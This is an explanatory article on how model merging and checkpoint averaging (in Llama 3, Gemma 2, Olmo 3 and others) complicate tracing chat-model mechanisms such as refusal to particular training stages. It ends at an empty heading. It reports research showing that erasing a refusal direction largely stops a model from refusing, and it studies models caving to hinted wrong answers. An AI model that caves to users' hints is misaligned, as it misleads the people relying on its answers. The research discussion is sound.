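# How model merging and checkpoint averaging confound tracing a chat model's mechanisms to training stages

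## What it means to trace a mechanism to a training stage

Developers train a chat model in several stages to answer people's requests. Researchers who study these models' internals often want to know which stage produced a given mechanism. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests because of the example conversations it learned to imitate, or because of rewards it received later. Merging, which averages the weights of several separately trained models, makes this harder to determine because the resulting model has more than one training history. Many developers release merged models, including Meta (Llama 3) and Google (Gemma 2).

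### The stages of training

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input text into output text. Training adjusts them in small steps. A checkpoint is the complete set of weights saved at one point during training. A run is one execution of training, with one choice of data, settings and random seed (the seed determines random choices, such as the order of the examples). A stage is a part of the training sequence with its own objective.

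A model is first pre-trained on an enormous quantity of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, explains that the network learns a single skill during pre-training, which is predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions.

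Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. They then use reinforcement learning (RL) to adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. RL can also skip the reward model when a program can check the result, as with arithmetic or code. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports choosing checkable tasks because noise in a reward model could have swamped the training signal.

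The usual order is pre-training, SFT, preference training, then RL. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that follows this order, with two extra stages before SFT: midtraining on 100 billion tokens of selected data, and a stage that trains the model to handle longer texts. The team released the checkpoints from every stage. Developers often depart from this order, though. The Olmo 3 team also trained some models with RL directly on the base model. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) splits RL into several stages and puts the rewards that are hardest to game first, and the Mellum2 team ran RL twice, from two different SFT checkpoints.

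### Features, circuits and the example of refusal

A chat model's refusal of harmful requests is a good running example because several groups have looked for its mechanism in both base and chat models. As a model reads a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that tracks a describable property of the input or output. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found a single direction in each that controls refusal. Erasing this direction largely stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

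Describing refusal with one direction is probably a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for separate sets of prompts, then breaks them into finer features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is an auxiliary network that learns to represent activations using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. It learns these features without labels, and researchers name each one afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active.

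A circuit is a set of connected components that together compute a particular behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary method related to the SAE to trace a refusal circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines, for example, to write an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Across many such requests, the researchers found that features for particular kinds of harm feed into features for harmful requests in general, which lead to the refusal.

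Features that are active together may not affect the output, so researchers intervene on the model to test whether they do. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace one component's output with its output on a different prompt, and check whether the answer changes. If the model refuses a harmful request but complies when a component's output is replaced with its output on a harmless one, that component carries some of the information on which the refusal depends. Ablation removes a component's contribution, and steering adds a direction to the activations.

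### Stage attribution is a counterfactual claim

Interventions like these establish what a mechanism does in one finished checkpoint. Attributing the mechanism to a training stage means claiming that it would be absent or weaker if the developer had left out or changed that stage. For example, "refusal came from SFT" means that the same base model, put through the same later stages, would have no refusal mechanism or a weaker one if the developer had skipped SFT or used SFT data without refusals. These two changes may have different effects, so a careful researcher states which one they mean.

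Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize that pre-training gives the model separate features for many kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then combines these into general features for harmful requests. In support, they report that the harm-specific features are active mostly on text like the pre-training data, and that dictionaries trained only on pre-training data contained very few refusal features. The second observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dictionary trained on ordinary text has little chance to learn features that are active in conversations, regardless of which training stage produced them.

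The direct way to test whether a training stage produced a mechanism is to compare the model with one that has a different training history. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares nearly 300 checkpoints that differ in their post-training stages and data mixtures, but few teams could afford to train such a set at the size of a production model. Researchers therefore use cheaper evidence, and much of it supports some claim other than that the stage produced the mechanism.

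Tracing a mechanism to a training stage can mean finding the stage after which it first becomes visible. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often versions of Llama-3.1-8B open their reply to a harmful prompt with a stock refusal phrase. The base model did so 21% of the time, an SFT model 99% and Meta's final Instruct model 98%. These results don't show that SFT created refusal, because the base model already refuses a fifth of these prompts, and a mechanism can be present in a model without showing up under a particular test.

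*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) shows that the prompt format can make post-training appear to increase a behavior. The paper studies caving, in which a model that can answer a multiple-choice question correctly switches to a wrong option once the prompt hints at it. When base and post-trained models were both tested in chat format, post-training seemed to increase caving in four of six model families. But four of the six base models could hardly answer anything correctly in that format, so they had few right answers to abandon. In plain text, which both kinds of model can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four families that had shown it.

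Tracing a mechanism to a training stage can mean finding the stage in which it changed most. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows OLMo-2-7B through four public checkpoints using a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the model's activations. The probe's score rises from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then levels off. The paper says this does not establish which stage formed the underlying representation, since SFT may have made an existing one easier to read.

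The size of a change in the weights is also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Gupta and colleagues identified the attention heads behind caving (heads are the components that move information between positions in the text) and copied the base model's query and output weights for those heads into the post-trained model. Caving barely changed, so post-training's changes to those weights did not account for the difference in behaviour. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base on about 200 generic assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to raise its caving in chat format to the level of a model trained on 939,000 examples. Size still matters when the change is very small. In a 70-billion-weight model, the final RL stage had no measurable effect on how far hints swayed the answer, but that stage had changed the weights 45 times less than its counterpart in the 8-billion-weight model,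 so the null result is weak evidence about RL's effect at that scale.

A stage is a type of training that a developer may run many times. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates at the SFT stage alone. A mechanism found after one run could come from that run's seed or settings, so an attribution to SFT should hold when the stage is rerun. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measures post-training effects against run-to-run noise. It also warns that the base model largely determines the level of the quantity it studies, so a value from a single checkpoint "is never safe to read as an RL effect".

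The Llama figures above have a related problem. The SFT model in that comparison is Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from Meta's base model. Meta did not train its Instruct model from Tulu 3, so 21%, 99% and 98% do not come from successive stages of one model's training. The two models also differ internally. When Du and colleagues added the base model's refusal direction to the activations on harmless prompts, the Tulu model refused 85% of them and Meta's Instruct model refused 8%.

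### Each stage starts from the last

A researcher who has every checkpoint and makes none of these mistakes still cannot cleanly separate the stages' effects, because each stage starts from the previous one's weights and may only amplify what is already there. Caving to a hint is the best worked example. In three of the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested this way, patching eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers. Heads of this kind already exist before post-training, and assistant tuning makes the model use them in chat format. The final RL stage then increased the hint's influence in 12 of 13 comparisons with the preceding DPO checkpoint. In two of the smaller models, swapping the two checkpoints' attention patterns in six middle layers moved each checkpoint 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level, at least for hints in which the user suggests an answer.

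Caving can be attributed to pre-training, assistant tuning and RL at once. Without pre-training, there would be no heads for it to use. Without assistant tuning, the base model would rarely cave in chat format, and without RL, the effect would be weaker. There is no reason for the stages' shares to add up to 100%.

The effect of a stage also depends on the checkpoint it starts from, so a claim about the effect of RL is incomplete unless it names that checkpoint. According to the research that *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews, RL after SFT tends to sharpen the model's outputs, making answers that were already likely even more likely. RL applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint can do more, raising both the success rate on a single attempt and the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Some SFT checkpoints score higher than others before RL but end up weaker after the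 same RL.

Amplification doesn't explain every mechanism either, and the main evidence is refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tracked the refusal direction and a small set of directions that represent moral content through the Olmo 3 checkpoints. The moral directions had almost reached their final form by the end of pre-training. SFT rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and DPO and RL then left them unchanged. For refusal, he compared the chat model's direction with its nearest equivalent in the base model by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.155, about twice his chance baseline, and he concludes that post-training largely built the refusal mechanism afresh.

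Arditi and colleagues, on the other hand, reported that the chat model's refusal direction is already active in base models, and suggested that fine-tuning repurposes it. The two findings can be reconciled, because a base model's activations can vary along a direction according to whether a request is harmful without that direction triggering a refusal. Post-training could then connect this existing representation of harm to refusal, much as Lindsey and colleagues suppose. In that case, post-training would have produced the trigger for refusal but not the representation of harm, so an attribution has to specify which part of the circuit it covers.

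### What a merge adds

A training step turns one checkpoint into the next, so a checkpoint that comes directly from training has a single predecessor. A merge is any computation that builds one set of weights from several checkpoints, called its parents, without further training. In their survey *Deep Model Merging*, Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024) warn that plain averaging, with certain exceptions, causes destructive interference, in which the combined weights overwrite information that the original models held.

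*Limite 1B* (2026) describes one case where averaging worked. The team trained three models from the same base checkpoint on a mixture of about 6 billion tokens, varying the data order and learning rate, then took a plain average of their weights. The average scored higher on MATH-500, a set of math problems, than the base checkpoint or any of the three models. But none of the three runs produced the averaged weights, so someone who finds a circuit in the released model cannot trace it back along a single run to see when it appeared. The circuit may exist in one of the three models, in all of them, or in none of them in quite the form it has in the average.

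This makes merging a confound, meaning a second factor that varies with the one under study and could produce the same result. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) encounters a simple example when examining whether post-training makes models invent more references. Closed commercial models can't be used to answer this question because their developers offer no base versions for comparison, so the effect of post-training can't be separated from other differences between models. Merging causes the same problem within a single model family. If a developer both trained with RL and averaged checkpoints between the released SFT model and the released chat model, either step could have produced a circuit found only in the chat model.

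How much merging complicates tracing a mechanism to a training stage depends on the parent models. In a within-stage merge, the parents all come from the same stage, as when Ettinger and colleagues merged two parallel midtraining runs for their 32-billion-parameter base model. Attributing a mechanism to that stage still makes sense, because without the stage none of the parents would exist. But crediting the mechanism to one run requires further evidence, and any effect of the averaging itself remains mixed with the effect of the training.

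An across-stage merge combines parents from different training stages, such as an SFT model and an RL model, so it has no single place in the training order. A refusal circuit in the merged model could have come from the SFT parent or from the RL parent, which may itself descend from that same SFT model. What the model would have been like without RL is also ambiguous, because the answer depends on whether the RL parent would have been replaced by another SFT model, by a larger share of the existing one, or by nothing, in which case there would have been no merge.

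## Finding the merges in a model's history

The first step is to find out which checkpoints or models a released model was merged from. Often the only evidence is a sentence or two in a long technical report. Teams also use different terms, such as averaging, merging, souping, stochastic weight averaging and Polyak averaging, for methods that all combine several sets of weights into one.

A lineage graph, a diagram in which training steps and merges connect checkpoints, helps to keep track of a model's history. Solid arrows show where weights pass from one checkpoint to the next. It also helps to add dashed arrows where one model influences another only through data or rewards, for instance by writing the other's training examples.

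The next step is to identify the last stage each parent of every merge went through, and to label the merge within-stage if those stages match or across-stage if they differ. If the report doesn't make this clear, the merge is undetermined, and an attribution must either hold under every reading the report allows or state which reading it assumes.

### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) covers models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights and describes averaging at two points. The first is at the end of pre-training, after a final phase called annealing, in which Meta lowered the learning rate to zero and raised the share of high-quality data. Meta then averaged checkpoints from this phase to produce the base model. The base model that researchers compare with the chat model is therefore itself a merge, though a fairly harmless one, because the averaged checkpoints all come from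 nearby points in one training run.

The report gives the length of this phase as 40 million tokens, which is probably a misprint. The team was training on batches of 16 million tokens by then, so the phase would have lasted fewer than three training steps, hardly enough to produce checkpoints worth averaging. The team's other annealing runs, which tested the value of small datasets, lasted 40 billion tokens.

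The second point is post-training, where the team trained a reward model, then ran SFT, then DPO. A single sentence covers the merging: at each of these stages the team averages "models obtained from experiments using various versions of data or hyperparameters". The parents of each average come from the same stage, so these merges are within-stage. One round of post-training looks like this:

```
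base model ---> SFT runs ---> AVERAGE ---> DPO runs ---> AVERAGE = chat model
                   ^
                   :  (chooses the answers to imitate)
                   :
base model ---> reward-model runs ---> AVERAGE
```

The diagram shows the DPO runs starting from the SFT average, which is the natural reading of the sentence but isn't explicit in it. If each DPO run started from a different SFT model, the models combined in the last average would differ in both their SFT and their DPO.

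The averaged reward model belongs on a dashed arrow because its weights never enter the chat model. For each prompt, the team sampled between 10 and 30 answers from its latest chat model and used the reward model to pick the best one for the SFT data. The team also used reward scores to filter examples. Averaging the reward models can therefore change what the chat model learns, but it can't put parts of different reward models' circuits into the chat model's weights.

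The team repeated this procedure six times, collecting new data in each round. The number of merges on the path from pre-training to the released chat model depends on whether each round started from the base model or from the previous round's chat model. The report describes SFT as fine-tuning "the pre-trained language model", which suggests that each round started from the base model. In that case, the path has only three merges: the annealing average, the last SFT average and the last DPO average. If each round continued from the previous one, and the team averaged in every round, there would be 13.

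Even with a fresh start, a round is still affected by earlier rounds through its data. The chat model that wrote the candidate answers for round six had already been through DPO in round five, so a behavior that DPO introduced in one round could appear in the next round's SFT examples. "The model without DPO" could therefore mean a model that skipped DPO only in the last round, or one whose SFT data also came from models without DPO. The two could behave quite differently, even if Meta had never averaged any models.

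The data matters a great deal for refusal. In early rounds, the team noticed that its data was full of undesirable patterns, including an over-apologetic tone. It identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and adjusted how often they appeared. Du and colleagues measured refusal in Meta's Instruct model by counting stock phrases of this kind, so their results may partly reflect a decision about data cleaning.

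The graph needs one more dashed arrow, for a code specialist. Meta branched off the main pre-training run, trained the branch on another trillion tokens, mostly code, and then post-trained it separately. The report describes this specialist only as a source of data, not as one of the models merged into Llama 3. The specialist helped to collect human annotations, generated programming examples and supplied candidate answers to coding prompts.

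Interpretability researchers mostly work on the smaller Llama models, but the Llama team's description of post-training applies to the 405-billion-weight model unless stated otherwise. The team reports using a similar pre-training recipe for the 8B and 70B models, and it trained them partly on data from the largest one. Meta probably averaged the smaller models too, but for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the post-training merges are an inference.

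Each of these merges combines models from the same training stage, so it still makes sense to attribute a circuit in Llama 3 to SFT as a whole. A narrower claim, such as that the circuit came from a particular version of the SFT data, can't be supported unless Meta releases the models it merged.

### Gemma 2

Google's Gemma 2 models are post-trained in two phases, SFT and then RL against a reward model. In *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma team describes the merging twice, and the descriptions don't obviously match. In the overview of post-training, the team says it averages "the models obtained after each phase". In a later paragraph on model merging, it describes averaging models from several runs of the pipeline with different hyperparameters, and cites Ramé and colleagues, who developed WARP (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies), a 2024 alignment method that averages weights in three ways.

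Taken literally, the first description could mean that the team averaged the model it had after SFT with the model it had after RL:

```
base model ---> SFT model ---> RL model
                    |              |
                    +--> AVERAGE <-+
                            |
                    released chat model
```

This is an across-stage merge. If the RL model has weight λ in the average and the SFT model has the rest, the result is

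θ = (1 − λ) θ_SFT + λ θ_RL = θ_SFT + λ (θ_RL − θ_SFT),

where θ stands for a complete set of weights. The released model would then be the SFT model plus a fraction λ of the change that RL made. With equal shares, it would keep half of that change.

The second description suggests several complete runs, with an average only at the end (the number three is for illustration):

```
base model ---> SFT run 1 ---> RL run 1 ---+
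base model ---> SFT run 2 ---> RL run 2 ---+--> AVERAGE = released chat model
base model ---> SFT run 3 ---> RL run 3 ---+
```

Here all three parents have finished RL, so the merge is within-stage. Averaging keeps a weight change at full size if all three runs share it, and shrinks it to a third if it occurs in only one.

A third reading fits both sentences. "The models obtained after each phase" could mean the batch of parallel models that each phase produces, in which case Google averaged twice, much as Meta did:

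```
base model ---> SFT runs ---> AVERAGE ---> RL runs ---> AVERAGE = released chat model
```

The readings differ most in what they imply about a model without RL. Any claim that RL produced a mechanism depends on a comparison with such a model.

| Reading | Parents of the final average | Label | The model "without RL" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average across phases | One SFT model and one RL model | Across-stage | Unclear: the SFT model alone, or an average with some other parent |
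| Average of complete runs | RL models, each with its own SFT | Within-stage | An average of the SFT models from those runs |
| Average after each phase | RL models that share an SFT average | Within-stage | The SFT average |

Suppose SFT builds a refusal circuit and RL then removes it. If Google averaged across phases, the SFT parent could restore part of the circuit, and a researcher who found it in the released model might wrongly conclude that it had survived RL. Under the other two readings, finding the circuit there would be much better evidence that it survived, because every parent had been through RL.

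The third reading is the simplest way to reconcile the two sentences. The first reading can't be a complete explanation, because the team ran its pipeline more than once. But the SFT model could still contribute to the final weights, since one of WARP's three averages mixes the merged RL model with the checkpoint from which RL started. If Google used the full method, the Gemma 2 merge is partly across-stage. It is therefore safest to label the merge undetermined.

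Under all three readings, a mechanism that is absent from the base model and present in the chat model came from post-training as a whole, because every parent descends from the base model and the differences between them all arose after pre-training. (I count an interaction created by the averaging itself as part of post-training.) The team found that examples encouraging hedging and refusals, which it included to reduce hallucinations, improved factuality scores. This makes SFT in particular a plausible source for refusals of questions the model can't answer, though it is not evidence about refusals of harmful requests.

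Gemma 2 also needs dashed arrows. A larger teacher model wrote most of the SFT responses, and the 2B and 9B models learned during pre-training to match a larger model's predictions instead of learning from the text alone. The reward model was about ten times the size of the chat model. The report doesn't mention checkpoint averaging in pre-training, but it covers averaging in only two sentences of the post-training section, so the omission doesn't prove there was none.

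### What the reports leave out

Both reports establish that merging took place but omit nearly everything else a tracing study would need. Other developers have published such details, and their figures give an idea of what is missing.

The most basic detail that reports omit is the number of parents. If ten parents are averaged with equal shares, a weight change found in only one of them is reduced to a tenth of its size, while with two parents it is reduced to half. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the midtraining averages had three parents for the 7B model and four each for the 13B and 32B models.

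Neither Meta nor Google gives the coefficients (each parent's share of the average). Equal shares are common but far from universal. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model that averages the last six pre-training checkpoints, spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart, and gives larger shares to the more recent ones, which keeps the average close to the end of the run. Because the report gives the spacing and the weighting scheme, someone with the six checkpoints could approximately rebuild the merge.

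The reports also don't explain how the parents differed. Meta's phrase "various versions of data or hyperparameters" covers everything from a small change in learning rate to the removal of all refusal examples. If only the learning rate changed slightly, the parents are nearly identical, and it hardly matters which one a circuit came from. If one parent's data had no refusal examples, the merge combines a model that learned to refuse from SFT with one that didn't. Parents can differ even within one stage. For the larger OLMo 2 models, three of the four parents trained on a 100-billion-token sample and the fourth on 300 billion tokens.

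Finally, the graph omits the candidates that the developers rejected. Teams usually try several merges and keep the one that scores best, so the released model also depends on a selection that the graph doesn't show. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe this step in unusual detail in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. They built 22 merges of Soofi S, their base model with about 30 billion weights, from checkpoints near the end of pre-training. Some averaged up to 16 checkpoints and others blended just two. They list the checkpoints and weighting schemes and report scores for the best of the merges.

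They adopted none of the merges. The best one raised accuracy on German tests from 80.10% to 80.34% but lowered it on English tests from 77.39% to 77.28%. It also predicted German text better and English text worse. Seven merges ranked above the checkpoint they kept on their own summary measure, which averages ranks over these four results. A team with slightly different priorities could easily have released a merge, and if the report had been less thorough, nobody outside the team would have known how close the decision was.

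Two smaller gaps in a report can also mislead readers. The report may not identify the merging method, and "average" can refer loosely to something more elaborate than a weighted mean. It also may not specify whether the next stage started from the merged model or from one of its parents. If that stage started from a parent, the merge isn't part of the released model's history.

### Merging in 2025 and 2026

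Merging has remained common since Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and recent reports place it at every point from pre-training to RL. Many merges now happen before post-training begins. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes averaging recent checkpoints throughout pre-training to measure the model's quality more steadily, because individual checkpoints' scores fluctuate while the learning rate is high. The team started post-training from a base checkpoint that was itself an average over a 500-billion-token window.

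This use of merging can mislead anyone who studies when a mechanism appears in pre-training. A published score curve may describe averages that the team built for evaluation, with weights that no training step produced. Averaging over a long window also makes it harder to date a circuit. If the circuit formed halfway through the window, the average combines checkpoints with and without it.

A researcher has the best chance of drawing a complete graph for the Olmo 3 models, because the Allen Institute for AI released their intermediate checkpoints. The 32B model's training included other merges besides the one that combined two midtraining runs. In an account of how long training took, Ettinger and colleagues mention merges in the long-context stage, which was a single run, and after the sweep over four learning rates at the SFT stage. The long-context merges must therefore combine checkpoints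 from one run, while the SFT merges probably combine parallel runs.

All of these merges are within a single stage, but comparing the base model with an averaged SFT checkpoint still mixes the effect of averaging with that of SFT. The RL stage looks simpler, since the account of it mentions no merge. The team produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B by continuing its best RL run for another 21 days.

In post-training, developers merge checkpoints from a single run and models from separate runs. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish model whose developers compared several merging methods and got the best results from an equally weighted average. They averaged three models from different phases of one preference-training run, which used a variant of DPO. Before that stage, they also merged models from separate SFT runs, so the model's history includes both kinds of within-stage merge.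 In a further experiment, they added the original base model to the three preference-trained ones. This across-stage merge would dilute all the changes made in post-training, including those from SFT.

Some papers describe the arithmetic of a merge precisely but leave the parents' training stages unclear. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model for office work that started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The developers merged two parents with the same architecture and lineage. They matched up the parts of the two networks, planned to abandon the merge if the parts aligned poorly, and recomputed samples of the result to check it. "The same lineage" could describe two RL checkpoints, or an SFT checkpoint and its own RL descendant.

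The Occamy merge also shows that a model's parts can have different histories. When only one parent had a given component, such as the module that drafts several tokens ahead to speed up generation, the developers copied it unchanged. A lineage graph for the whole model would show two parents, but that component has only one. Anyone tracing a circuit should check whether the merge covered its components.

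The merge that matters most for attributions to RL combines several specialist models. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes one such merge, in a model that the Russian company T-Tech uses in production. The researchers started from Qwen3-32B and ran SFT once on a mixture of all their data. From that checkpoint they trained three specialists in separate RL runs, one each for general conversation, following precise instructions and calling software functions. They then merged the specialists in two steps with SLERP, which averages two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line.

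```
                         +--> instruction expert ------+
                         |                             +--> MERGE --+
base ---> SFT model -----+--> function-calling expert -+            +--> MERGE = deployed model
                         |                                          |
                         +--> general expert -----------------------+
```

The team didn't merge at the SFT stage because a single run on mixed data did about as well as separate runs for each skill. They merged at the RL stage because the rewards interfered with each other when trained together. On a Russian-language test of function calling, one RL run with all three rewards scored 60.9, and the merged experts scored 66.0. That joint run did slightly better than the merge at conversation. Another joint run, which started from the general expert, roughly matched the merge but needed 1.7 times the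 training budget.

Every parent comes from RL, so this is a within-stage merge, but attributing a circuit to RL is vague here because the three experts were trained with different data and rewards. The team's scores allow a more specific attribution, at least for behaviour. On the function-calling test, the SFT model scored 58.2, the function-calling expert 66.7, the general expert 55.6 and the instruction expert 59.8. The merged model scored 66.0, so close to the function-calling expert's score that this expert is the obvious source of the improvement. Benchmark scores can't show whether the merged model uses the same circuit as that expert.

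The graph should also record the order of the merges. With identical coefficients, merging the instruction and function-calling experts first and then adding the general expert gave 69.0 on the company's own benchmark, while the two other orders gave 65.1 and 66.0. Some of this difference may come from each expert's share of the final model rather than the order itself, because an expert added in the second step can end up with a larger or smaller share than one merged in the first.

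### Distillation as the alternative

Tsymboi and colleagues call training separate experts and merging their weights a standard step in large post-training systems. Yet many developers now combine their experts by distillation instead. In *Replay, Don't Resample*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026) say the common recipe at the frontier is to train one RL expert per domain from a shared SFT checkpoint, then distil them all into a single student. They name Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash as models built this way. Usually, the student writes its own answers, and the expert for the relevant domain scores each token by how likely the expert would have been to produce it.

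Distillation takes far more compute than averaging but tends to work better. Yue and colleagues tested both on a 4-billion-weight model, with one expert each for mathematics, answering questions by searching Wikipedia, and querying databases. Across the three domains, the SFT checkpoint averaged 28.2 points and the experts, each in its own domain, averaged 59.3. A plain average of the experts' weights reached 46.1. TIES, a merging method that tries to remove conflicts between the parent models, reached 56.8 without further training. Standard distillation reached 58.1, and their version, which uses less compute by reusing the logs of the experts' own training, reached 58.6. TIES had the best search score of any combined model, so merging is still a serious option when training time is limited.

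Merging and distillation look quite different on a lineage graph. A distilled model's weights come from the SFT checkpoint through one ordinary training run, and dashed arrows connect the experts to that run. If the developer saved checkpoints during the run, a researcher could watch a circuit form, which is impossible with a merge because the averaged weights appear in a single step. But none of the experts' weights are in the student, so a circuit in the student may do the same job as one in an expert without sharing its internal structure.

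A habit can still pass from expert to student in this way. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, the search expert drifted into using all its allowed search turns, and by the end of its training it hit the limit in about 60% of its attempts. A student that learned from this expert hit the limit in 80% of its attempts from step 50 onward. The expert seems to have brought the habit on sooner, but it is not the only possible source, because models trained by RL on all three domains without a teacher developed the same habit around step 200.

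## What each merging method does to the parents' weights

A lineage graph shows which checkpoints went into a merge, but the same parents can produce very different models depending on the merging method. Some methods blend every parent into every weight, while others take one weight from one parent and the next from another. Anyone tracing a circuit through a merge needs to know which kind the developer used, because a circuit consists of many weights that work together.

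In the formulas below, θ_0 is the parents' starting checkpoint, and θ_1, θ_2 and so on are the parents. A parent's task vector, τ_i = θ_i − θ_0, lists how much fine-tuning changed each weight. A weight in the merged model can be attributed to a parent if its change from θ_0 comes from that parent's task vector alone.

### Averaging along one run

The simplest merges use checkpoints from a single run. Ruppert in 1988, and Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, studied such averages for simpler optimization problems, which is why some technical reports speak of Polyak averaging. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, turned the idea into a recipe for neural networks called stochastic weight averaging. The developer takes a network that is mostly or fully trained and continues training it with a learning rate that stays high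 or repeatedly jumps back up. At regular intervals the developer saves a checkpoint θ and adds it to a running average:

θ_avg ← (n θ_avg + θ) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of checkpoints already in the average, so all of them end up with equal shares.

Averaging is meant to bring the weights closer to the middle of a region of good weights. Training with a high learning rate moves them around the edge of that region without settling in the middle. In the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues on image classifiers, the averaged network often fitted the training data slightly worse than the ordinary one but made fewer errors on new images. Ten epochs (passes through the training data) of this procedure raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points.

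An exponential moving average (EMA) gives recent checkpoints larger shares. After every training step, the developer computes

θ_ema ← (1 − μ) θ_ema + μ θ

where μ is a small number. A checkpoint from k steps ago then has a share of μ(1 − μ)^k. With μ = 0.01, that share halves about every 69 steps.

Each weight in these averages is a blend of the values it had at different times in one run. No other run could have supplied it, but a researcher may still want to know when a change arose, and equal shares for the checkpoints don't mean equal shares for the training between them. The average of four successive checkpoints is

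(θ_1 + θ_2 + θ_3 + θ_4) / 4 = θ_1 + ¾ (θ_2 − θ_1) + ½ (θ_3 − θ_2) + ¼ (θ_4 − θ_3).

An equal average of four checkpoints keeps all the weight changes made before the first checkpoint, but only a quarter of each change made between the third and fourth. Giving recent checkpoints larger shares of the average, as the developers of A.X K2 did, preserves more of the late changes.

### Model soups

A model soup averages the final checkpoints of several runs that started from the same place. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, proposed it as a use for the models that developers normally throw away. A team that tries many hyperparameter settings usually keeps the best model and discards the rest. Averaging some of them costs no further training, and the result is no slower to run than a single model. The uniform soup gives all k models equal shares:

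θ_soup = (θ_1 + … + θ_k) / k = θ_0 + (τ_1 + … + τ_k) / k

One bad run can lower a uniform soup's accuracy, so the paper's main method is the greedy soup. The developer ranks the models by accuracy on held-out data, starts with the best, and tries adding each of the others to the average in turn, keeping it only if the average's held-out accuracy doesn't fall. In a test with 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text, the best single model scored 80.38% on ImageNet, the uniform soup 79.97% and the greedy soup 81.03%. On five harder variants of the test, the uniform soup did best with 51.45%, followed by the greedy soup with 50.75% and the single model with 47.83%. A third version, the learned soup, fits the coefficients by gradient descent and can fit separate ones for each layer, so a parent may have a large share in one layer and almost none in the next.

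All of this depends on the parents sharing a starting point. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights tend to stay in one region of weights that perform well, so the points between them also perform well. Networks trained separately from scratch usually share no such region, and averaging them can produce a model that loses the abilities of both.

A weight in a soup can be attributed to one parent only if the other parents left it unchanged. The parents' weights also can't be recovered from the average alone. If a weight in a two-parent soup is 1 higher than in θ_0, both parents may have raised it by 1, or one may have raised it by 4 while the other lowered it by 2. Someone with the parents' weights can see which happened, but the merged value still depends on both. Greedy selection also makes the number of parents uncertain, since a soup reported as coming from a sweep over dozens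 of settings may include only a few of the resulting models.

### Task arithmetic

Averaging is one way to combine task vectors, but a developer can also add them at full size, or subtract them. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, wrote the general recipe as

θ_new = θ_0 + λ (τ_1 + … + τ_k)

and chose the scale λ by testing several values on held-out data. Setting λ to 1/k gives the uniform soup. Larger values keep more of each parent's change, which is useful when the parents learned different tasks and the developer wants one model that can do them all. Adding two image-classification task vectors gave a model with 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. With all eight tasks, the best result was 91.2%.

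*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) gives each task vector in the merge its own coefficient, which may be any real number. A negative coefficient subtracts what a parent learned. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. This complicates attribution, because the final model became less toxic through a run that trained a model to be more toxic and contained no examples of polite behaviour.

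Task arithmetic sets every weight using a weighted sum of the parents' changes, so assigning a weight to one parent is no easier than in a soup. This is true even when the task vectors are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), because orthogonal vectors can change the same weights. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, and both change both weights. Their sum is (2, 0), in which the second weight shows no trace of either parent. Task vectors for different tasks are often nearly orthogonal, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that addition relies on this property to combine skills without interference. The survey also warns that the analogy with ordinary vector addition is imperfect, because a network is non-linear and the combined changes can interact in ways that neither parent showed.

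### Spherical interpolation

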